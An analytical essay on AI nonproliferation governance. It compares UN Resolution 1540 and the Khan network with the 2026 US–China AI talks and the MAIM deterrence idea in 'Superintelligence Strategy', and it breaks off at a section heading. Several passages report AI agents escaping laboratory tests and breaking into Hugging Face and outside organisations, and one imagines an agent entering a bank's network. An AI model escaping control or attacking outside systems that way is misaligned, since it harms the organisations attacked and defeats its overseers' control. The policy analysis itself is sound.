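The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE had broken neither the NPT nor Malaysian law. They argued that the treaty controlled nuclear material, not general-purpose components, and that Malaysia's atomic energy law did not cover such parts. Even Malaysia's nuclear experts, shown photographs of the seized goods, could not say with confidence that they were centrifuge parts. The police had an obvious interest in clearing a Malaysian company, but Albright and Hinderstein, who did not, also found that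 many suppliers did not know what they were making, and that the network looked for countries with good workshops and weak export laws.

Some governments did break their commitments. Iran and Libya lied to the IAEA, and Turkey and South Africa failed to enforce the export controls they had accepted as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Much of the technology came from Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT and so had no duty under it to stop Khan.

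### What the resolution requires

President George W. Bush proposed a resolution to the UN in September 2003, shortly before the seizure at Taranto. The following February, in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2004) publicly described the Khan network and urged the Council to act quickly. The five permanent members had been discussing an American draft among themselves since December, and according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, they did so for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how the plan narrowed into a code of conduct that all five could accept.

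The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) sets out states' main duties in its first three numbered paragraphs. A state must not support non-state actors that try to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, acquire, transport or use such weapons, or to help or finance someone who does. It must also control the relevant materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders, and regulating exports and the services and money that support them. Under these rules, Malaysia would have needed a law covering centrifuge parts. It passed a general law on strategic exports in 2010.

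The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Khan does not fit this definition neatly. He was on the Pakistani government's payroll throughout, and although he later insisted that he had acted alone, many experts doubted it. His known customers were all governments. An AI company working under contract to a sponsor's government would be similarly hard to classify.

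### Why it binds states that never signed

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but every UN member has agreed, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII of the Charter lets the Council order measures once it has identified a threat to international peace, and in Resolution 1540 it identified the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as one. The Council used "decides" for the duties it meant to be binding and "calls upon" for most of its requests. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the resolution nevertheless does not authorise anyone to use force.

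Resolution 1540 exempts the permanent members' arsenals in a different way from the NPT. It formally binds all states equally, and the United States must guard its nuclear material just as Malaysia must. But its bans concern non-state actors, and no paragraph limits what a government may build for itself. A state with thousands of warheads can therefore comply fully by guarding them well and keeping them from private buyers. Under paragraph 5, the resolution does not change any state's rights or obligations under the NPT, so the five permanent members keep the status that the treaty gave them.

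### A committee without inspectors

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to follow up the resolution. The Committee's experts keep a matrix on each state, a standard table that compares the laws and measures the state has adopted with the resolution's requirements. One row might record whether the state bans the private manufacture of biological weapons, and another whether it penalises breaches. The experts fill in the table from national reports and official public sources. The Committee cannot send inspectors to check enforcement, so an entry may show that a country licenses exports of machine parts but not whether its customs officers check shipments.

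The Committee's original mandate was for two years at most. In November 2022 the Council extended it to 30 November 2032, as WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022) reports. VOV World (2022) adds that the Committee must hold a comprehensive review of implementation after five years, around the end of 2027, and another before the mandate comes up for renewal.

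The latest comprehensive review took place in 2022. Early that year, according to a United Nations account, Mozambique's first report brought the number of states that had reported on their measures to 185, leaving eight of the 193 UN members that had never reported. The count is a weak measure of success because it includes any state that has described its measures, however poor they are. In August 2025, 21 years after the resolution was adopted, the Committee's chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, told the Council that states had made considerable progress but had still not fully implemented it, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting.

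The 1540 Committee also does not seem to be a high priority. It reported holding two formal meetings, five informal meetings and 29 outreach events in 2022. In March 2026, Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) noted that the Committee still had no chair for the year. The Council's presidency gave the annual briefing instead (Pavļuta-Deslandes, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, PR of Latvia to the United Nations*).

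It is hard to tell how much the resolution has achieved. RUSI finds that no network quite like Khan's has appeared since, but that may be due as much to his arrest and better intelligence as to new export laws. Iran and North Korea have kept buying parts abroad through their own agents. The resolution also relies on governments having control of their territory. In August 2015 the Islamic State group attacked the Syrian town of Marea with sulphur mustard, a chemical weapon, from an area where no government could enforce a ban on making it.

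### The Council as world legislature

The Security Council usually acts on a particular crisis, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but Resolution 1540 names no country, has no end date and requires every state to pass criminal laws. The Council had done something similar only once before, in a 2001 resolution on terrorist financing. In an open debate shortly before the vote, India and other states objected that the Charter does not make the Council a legislature. The resolution binds all 191 UN members, though only 15 had a vote, and members cannot withdraw from it as they could from a treaty.

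The permanent members' role makes this worse. They negotiated the text first, left their own arsenals alone, and can each veto any amendment. Hedley Bull's remark that great powers do smaller states an injustice when they impose their joint will describes the procedure well. Some other states did consent, though. *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2004), the UN Security Council's record of the adoption meeting, shows that the Philippines, Romania and Spain, then elected members, sponsored the draft along with France, Russia and Britain. The vote was unanimous and included Pakistan, which had shared some of India's doubts.

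Defenders reply that closing the gap was urgent. The Khan case had shown that a supplier could move to whichever country had no relevant law, so rules that covered only willing states would not have stopped him. Chatham House points out that the Council could act faster than states usually negotiate a treaty. The Council adopted the resolution about seven months after Bush proposed it, whereas the convention on nuclear terrorism that Russia proposed in 1997 came into force in 2007.

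Urgency is a good reason to act quickly, but not to make the duties permanent. The Council could have imposed them for five years while states negotiated a treaty. Although the Council passed the resolution quickly, states did not carry it out quickly, as the Committee's chair admitted in 2025.

The objection would carry more weight against an AI resolution. Almost no government wants its citizens to own nerve gas, so most states lost little by accepting Resolution 1540 except the cost of new laws and officials. Many governments do want their companies and universities to have advanced AI. China already complains about export controls that it considers protectionist. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that Chinese ambassador Fu Cong opposed the abuse of such controls in the name of non-proliferation at the Council's March 2026 briefing on the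 1540 Committee.

### Would it work for model weights and cloud access?

Fu also warned that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could be misused for proliferation. Resolution 1540 already covers part of that danger. If a private group used an AI model to design a biological weapon, it would be committing an act that the resolution requires every state to criminalise. The resolution does not apply to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, because it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An AI version of the resolution would have to control the models themselves, or access to them.

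Controls of this kind work only if officials can recognise what they are controlling. That was difficult enough with centrifuge parts, but Khan's customers still needed large, heavy machines, a supply of uranium, and skill. RUSI reports that much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates, and that analysts blame the difficulty of passing on expertise and the weakness of the Libyan state. Designs were easier to move. Albright and Hinderstein thought the network's library of drawings and manuals was the key to its success, and worried that digital copies could be used to start another network after Khan's arrest.

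A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are closer to that library than to a centrifuge. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can encrypt the file and send it abroad without passing a customs post. Unlike a set of drawings, the file is the finished product, so the recipient needs only suitable hardware and some engineering skill to use it. Lawyers can define such a file, as an American export rule did in January 2025 when it listed the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government withdrew the rule that May. But a border official has no practical way to find the file, and intercepting it serves no purpose once a developer has published the weights.

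AI chips fit Resolution 1540's export rules better, since officials can count them and track who buys them. Cloud access, in which a customer uses a model or rents chips in somebody else's data centre, fits only partly. No controlled object crosses a border, so those rules would need rewriting to cover the service itself. But the provider can keep records and cut a customer off, which an exporter cannot do after delivering a centrifuge. The weak point is that the provider may not know who its customer really is. Tahir used a computer company in Dubai as his front, and an AI customer could do the same, or spread a suspicious project over several accounts with different providers.

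The other requirement is a competent authority in every country that matters. For cloud services that may be only a few countries, because most of the computing capacity is in the United States and China. For weights, it is every country that holds a copy. If each of those countries independently has a 99 percent chance of preventing a leak in a given year, the chance of no leak that year is about 95 percent with copies in five countries and about 14 percent with copies in all 193 UN members. One leak could supply everyone, whereas one careless machine shop in Malaysia supplied only some of the parts for one customer.

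Keeping the most capable models in a few places would therefore help, but nearly all of those places would be laboratories in the sponsor states. An AI resolution based on Resolution 1540 would require the sponsors to secure the models' weights, but they would report on their own security to a committee they sat on, and no inspectors would check those reports.

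## The US–China talks of 2026 on keeping AI from non-state actors

In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington and Beijing would draw up a protocol to keep non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful AI models. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 had the same purpose for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This time the two countries with most of the models and chips would pursue it together. By early December they had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but they had not announced any rules for third countries, companies or terrorist groups.

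### Geneva, Lima and the alarm over Mythos

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive", and China's State Council published a similarly polite account. But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and quickly turned to American export controls. The meeting led to no joint statement, project or rules (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

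That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers such a ban unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind after the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had alarmed both governments.

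Bessent made his announcement on 14 May, in a television interview during President Trump's visit to Beijing. According to Reuters reporter Lawder, he also said there would probably be no such talks if China were ahead in AI. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then take it to the rest of the world.

On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported, but the official announcement did not say what the dialogue would cover. Washington had issued no formal statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* examined the preparations. After the May summit, Bessent's remarks were therefore the only evidence that the talks were about non-state actors.

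### One dialogue with two names

In late August, Bessent was still describing the agenda the same way. Around that time, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for talks: real security threats must be separated from mere technological competition, and the United States must show that any rules apply equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) treats the post as a signal from Beijing. According to Reuters, Washington proposed that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

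Officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two presidents met on 24 September but signed no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Instead, each government published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) on 25 September, and China published its list a day later.

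ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' passages on AI together, and they are nearly identical. Both governments wrote that they had set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that they would establish a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing called it the AI Dialogue and promised the next exchange "in November". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, whereas specialists use the term for systems far more capable than people. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two leaders had agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese passage does not use it.

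These two sentences are the firmest commitments of 2026, because both governments published them in almost the same words. They contain no protocol, no limit on any model and no mention of non-state actors.

The two governments soon gave different accounts of the dialogue. On 28 September Guo said that it should rest on mutual respect and reciprocity, and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Bessent described future talks on threats, including the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both accounts appear in Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

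### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. These were his hopes for the next meeting, and China had not published any matching text.

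Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to VOA, no written statement from the summit included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems.

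TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A human would be involved whether an officer approved a whole campaign in the morning and left software to choose every target that day, or had to confirm each strike.

Trump's comments make a detailed secret agreement unlikely. He said he and Xi both thought safety measures were good, at least on a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In his speech at the same summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

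It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue session both governments had promised for November. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe the leaders' conversations, and Bessent had said only that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists nuclear risks and UN reform, but not AI, among the topics of a joint statement by Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia. Older military channels were busier that month. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th. At the start of December, a fourth Trump–Xi meeting was due within days.

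### Chan's three measures, and the Chinese replies

What would a joint effort against non-state actors consist of? The most detailed public answers are in a collection of essays by members of an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since October 2019. The essays probably predate the May summit, since one of them looks ahead to 2026 as a period when relations might stabilise. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes three measures:

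1. Common safety guidelines. Developers in both countries would restrict what their released models do for users who want help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise an attacker could simply pick whichever country's models were less strict, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".
2. Shared information on attackers. The two sides would exchange examples of the prompts people had used, their patterns of behaviour and the groups that might be involved. Chan points out that the two countries have cooperated before, to a limited degree, against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.
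3. Emergency channels. A group might attack one country and make the attack appear to come from the other. A direct line would let the two governments establish who was responsible before either retaliated.

Only the emergency channel had become an official commitment by December. It is also the easiest measure for either government to accept, because each decides what to tell the other. Sharing information on attackers is harder, because a file of prompts that defeated an American model's safeguards would help Chinese military hackers as well as Chinese developers trying to fix the same weakness.

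Unlike a pure exemption, the common guidelines would require American and Chinese laboratories to accept limits on their own products, because a rule that stops terrorists from using a model has to apply to the company that provides it. The limits would apply only to released models, so a laboratory or an army could still train any model it liked and use it internally.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants, says the two governments might find this easier than other kinds of cooperation because "the objective is not to constrain each other's AI development". They would instead keep non-state actors from the most dangerous and uncontrollable capabilities, and from the inputs needed to build them. No official had described the bargain of a condominium so plainly. But if a capability really is uncontrollable, a government that keeps it from terrorists and retains it for itself cannot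 control it either.

Zheng calls cooperation between China and the United States necessary but "far from sufficient" for keeping AI from non-state actors. He credits the nuclear regime's success against such actors to its controls and national laws, and also to a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Because AI is cheap to use, widely sold and easy to copy, he expects controls on materials to work badly. He proposes that the two countries agree on red lines and then promote them through regional forums and the UN, where governments could clarify each state's duty to prevent misuse. The result would be similar to Resolution 1540, except that many more states would help write it. He also warns against denying countries the technology wholesale.

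Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, questions the division between states and non-state actors. Models, data, skilled people and cloud services move between governments, companies and individual developers, often across borders. A promise between two governments therefore excludes many of those who would have to keep it. Qi adds that AI becomes most dangerous when combined with weak institutions, for example when someone with a biological design tool also has access to a poorly supervised laboratory. If that laboratory is in a third country, only that country's government can supervise it properly, and it has less reason to help if the US and China are also trying to hold back its AI industry.

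Safety arbitrage explains why two sponsors may not be enough. If ten developers have models that can help with a pathogen, and the nine in the United States and China block such requests, a patient attacker will find the tenth. Chan would answer that almost all the top models come from the two countries, which is true of the newest ones. He and Zheng therefore differ mainly on which models are dangerous. If only the newest models give serious help to a terrorist, the two governments can control the supply until someone else catches up, but they are too late if older models are good enough and people can already download them.

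Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, doubts that compliance would be easy to check. Computers and biological laboratories are harder to identify than the large, distinctive sites that inspectors look for in conventional arms control, and governments have failed to agree on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He would screen people who want to use advanced DNA-synthesis equipment. But he thinks such measures will probably work only if the major powers share a purpose, so he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist. Zheng hopes to keep the problem of non-state actors separate from the wider rivalry, but O'Hanlon's argument implies that the rivalry will eventually interfere.

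### How much the talks should cover

Experts disagree about whether the dialogue should produce any limits. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical officials to meet regularly, compare how they test models, and reduce a few specific risks, including AI help with cyberattacks and weapons. Under their proposal, neither side would make its conduct depend on the other's, and the talks would leave out chip exports, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing its models. They cite the Lima statement as an example to follow. In their view, each government wanted human control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

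They compare this with two more ambitious ideas. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, imagines a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He would tighten controls on chip exports at the same time. MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments trust each other too little for either idea to be realistic.

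The Center for American Progress went further in September, after AI agents had escaped from laboratories' tests and attacked outside organisations that summer. It argued that the two governments should discuss loss of control and the speed of development. It asked for an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. It took the phrase "genuine security threat" from the CCTV post, hoping that Beijing would find it hard to reject its own language. The September texts provided for an emergency line and another meeting, but not for a working group on pacing.

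Much of this dispute is about whether a precaution is worth taking alone. A country that stops its models from explaining how to make nerve gas protects its own citizens, whatever the other country does. Exchanging methods helps both countries and requires no bargaining. But a country that slows the training of new models alone may lose its lead and still face the danger from its rival's programme. Bessent gave this reason on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Talks cannot overcome that objection if neither country's promises depend on the other's. The format that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend therefore suits non-state misuse fairly well, but it would do little about a race.

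A negotiation over pace might still fail. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In October McGuire himself said that September's results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, according to VOA. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits now.

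### How far this is a condominium

By December 2026 the two governments had made a small start on managing the danger together, but they had not begun to set rules for others.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Resolution 1540 | US–China talks, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | IAEA, with inspectors | Committee without inspectors | None, only a dialogue |
| What is controlled | Nuclear weapons, material and specialised equipment | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials | No agreed list of dangerous models or capabilities |
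| Duties on third parties | Forgo the bomb and accept inspection | Pass and enforce laws | None |
| Duties on sponsors | Do not transfer weapons; negotiate on disarmament | Pass and enforce the same laws | Hold the dialogue and set up the incident channel |
| Checks on sponsors | Voluntary inspection of some civilian sites | National reports | None announced |

Each government also treats the other as a state that needs restraining. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models, and in July it still limited one of them, Mythos 5, to approved American users. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said after the summit that an American lead was the best defence against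 "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The United States is using export controls on AI against China, which would have to be its fellow sponsor, whereas the nuclear superpowers joined the same exporters' club.

China has its own reasons to avoid a joint policy of denial. Chinese companies publish the weights of nearly all their models, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as a way to embed the models in other countries' infrastructure. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China made AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A ban on advanced AI for third parties would affect those partners. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that a few technological powers must not govern AI as a closed club. She also says China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules defined by the United States alone, which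 is close to what Bessent proposed in May.

Even with the political will, the two governments would struggle to run an agency. Asia Society finds a gap in both countries between the officials who understand advanced models and those with the authority to act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing such models, but it cannot stop a release. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release. In China, several ministries share responsibility for AI, but no body has clear authority to judge the risk from an advanced model.

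Accounts of the Geneva meeting show how hard it is to decide who counts as an expert. MacCarthy and Schonander think the meeting went badly because the United States sent technical people and China sent political ones. Asia Society says generalists ran the channel on both sides. On either account, the delegations could not have settled which models were too dangerous to spread. An agency that inspected third countries would need to make that judgment routinely, and neither sponsor yet has a settled way to make it about its own laboratories.

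### From terrorists to the sponsors' own systems

In May Bessent spoke of bad actors who might misuse American models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and by late September Bessent was also listing autonomous agents that nobody could control. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy cites the break-in as a reason to keep talking, and adds that a Chinese open-source model helped to contain the agents.

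Most of the experts who discussed the planned incident channel with VOA in October described similar events. Triolo thought a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents during AI research. A terrorist might carry out a deliberate attack, but an accident during advanced research would most likely begin in an American or Chinese laboratory.

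Triolo said that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the alerts. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and entered a Chinese bank's network, for example, the company would have to notice, report it to Washington and identify the bank, and an official would have to decide to tell Beijing. Beijing would get no warning through the channel if the company kept quiet or the official held back for fear of revealing a secret capability.

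An alert would still reduce the danger of war between the sponsors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and a quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would do less about loss of control, because the first message would come after the agent had escaped.

The closest the United States and China have come to agreeing on limits since 2024 has been on their own conduct. In Lima they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, they extended the principle to major military operations. They have published no text of the protocol against non-state actors, which was supposed to be the easy subject. One likely reason is that a general promise about one's own armed forces is easy to make when nobody will inspect them, while the protocol would require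 decisions about which models to withhold and which companies to restrict.

Some Chinese opinion has moved towards limiting AI systems themselves. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that fears about AI should not hold back its development. According to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, he would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Such a rule would have to cover advanced laboratories in both countries, and someone would have to test their models to determine which ones it applied to.

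## The "Superintelligence Strategy" of 2025: nonproliferation for others, deterrence between the leaders

In March 2025, more than a year before Bessent announced the talks with China, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the fullest plan so far for one set of rules for the leading AI states and another for everyone else. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes that governments control chips, secrets and models to keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. The United States and China would instead threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to dominate the world with AI. *Superintelligence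 Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that the United States stay competitive by making more of its own AI chips and adopting AI quickly. It therefore predicts that the leading programmes will keep growing until one of them frightens the other side.

### Chips, secrets and safeguards

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name three levers for nonproliferation: compute security, information security and AI security. Each resembles something governments already do with weapons.

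Compute security treats advanced AI chips like fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Governments would license sales, record where the chips are and send officials to check. Chip makers would report their buyers and build in features that reveal a chip's location or disable it if someone moves it without permission. Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them exactly instead of relying on measurements that have some error. But no fixed number of chips corresponds to the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

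The strategy's information security measures are modeled on the secrecy around bomb designs. Laboratories would have to protect their model weights and research ideas by limiting access, vetting staff and watching for unusual copying. Governments would have to share intelligence on likely thieves. The precedent is discouraging for stopping a capable state, since Soviet agents obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

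AI security concerns the models that customers are allowed to use. Laboratories would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, would filter their inputs and outputs, and would check who a customer is before helping with, say, advanced virology. Governments would decide which safeguards are good enough. The closest weapons precedent is probably the coded lock, which President Kennedy ordered for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962 to stop anyone who seized one from setting it off. A laboratory can keep safeguards in place on a model it runs itself, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

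All this would burden American companies as well as foreign ones. But the levers limit who may have powerful AI, and only MAIM limits how powerful a sponsor's own AI may become.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

The bid for dominance that Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country that achieved this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, perhaps enough to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. It could also lose control of what it had built. Other states would have reason to fear both outcomes. Deterrence would then take four steps, and each works only under certain conditions:

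1. One state detects the other's bid. The bid must leave signs that spies or satellites can pick up in time, and there must be no way to reach superintelligence without leaving them.
2. It judges the bid intolerable. Its leaders must believe that superintelligence would either put them at the rival's mercy or escape everyone's control. They must also be able to tell a bid from ordinary AI development.
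3. It threatens sabotage. It needs the means to wreck the project and the will to accept the consequences, and the rival must believe it has both. The rival must also know what would provoke an attack.
4. The rival holds back. Its leaders must respond to costs and benefits, and must expect to lose more by continuing than they might gain. They must also believe that stopping will keep them safe.

Most of these conditions come from *Refining MAIM* (2025), which adapts a checklist from the study of military deterrence. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants states to prevent advanced AI development altogether. Schelling argued that threats in general need to come with reassurance. A government has no reason to give up its project if it expects an attack either way.

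States have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A state could start by secretly degrading a training run, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre only if those failed. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, because it gives the other side several chances to back down. The plan also calls for building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

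Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so deterrence does not depend on weapons that can survive a first strike, as it does under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. China or the United States might also shut inspectors out if its data centres were destroyed, as Iran did after it was attacked.

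A country can threaten sabotage without having a leading AI programme. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia, with weak AI of its own, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leaders. Two powers that jointly sponsored AI oversight would therefore have to convince at least one other nuclear-armed state that neither of them was about to win.

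### Seeing a bid, and agreeing what counts as one

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's designers admit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. That is true, since rival states would spy on each other and their militaries would worry in any case. But a bid for superintelligence is still hard to detect, and a government that has promised to attack when it detects one needs more reliable intelligence than a government that has not.

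"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes greater transparency as the remedy, with chips that report their location and AI tools for inspecting data centres. It predicts that states will accept this because the alternative is sabotage. MIRI finds the argument circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, yet it is supposed to use that threat to obtain the means of detection. The state could threaten other targets instead, such as ordinary data centres, but other states have reason to resist such blackmail.

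The history of arms control gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support, since American and Soviet inspectors eventually visited each other's missile bases. But they were counting missiles, which change little from year to year. If the United States and China let each other inspect their leading laboratories, those programmes would no longer be fully exempt. In the most stable version of MAIM, the two sponsors partly give up their exemption to each other, but not to anyone else.

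Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists unclear red lines among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. A red line is a threshold that provokes a response when crossed, and Hendrycks proposes to draw it at the intelligence recursion.

MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a laboratory might never visibly cross the line. If AI systems did 30 percent of a laboratory's research one year, 50 percent the next and 70 percent the year after, a rival could object at any point, but no single step would look like a reason to risk a war. A developer can also get closer to autonomous research without aiming at it, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Engineers can then improve the model further after training,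 in ways they did not foresee, so a foreign spy has little chance of predicting the result.

David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if those projections prove wrong. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. Laws likewise constrain people even though they use imprecise words such as "reasonable".

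The power grid is a favourable example for "Superintelligence Strategy" because a national blackout is unmistakable and no company causes one in the normal course of business. But most of the leading AI companies say they plan to automate AI research, so a vague red line would run through work they regard as ordinary product development. Each government would be tempted to interpret the line generously for its own firms.

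### Sabotage that escalates, or only delays

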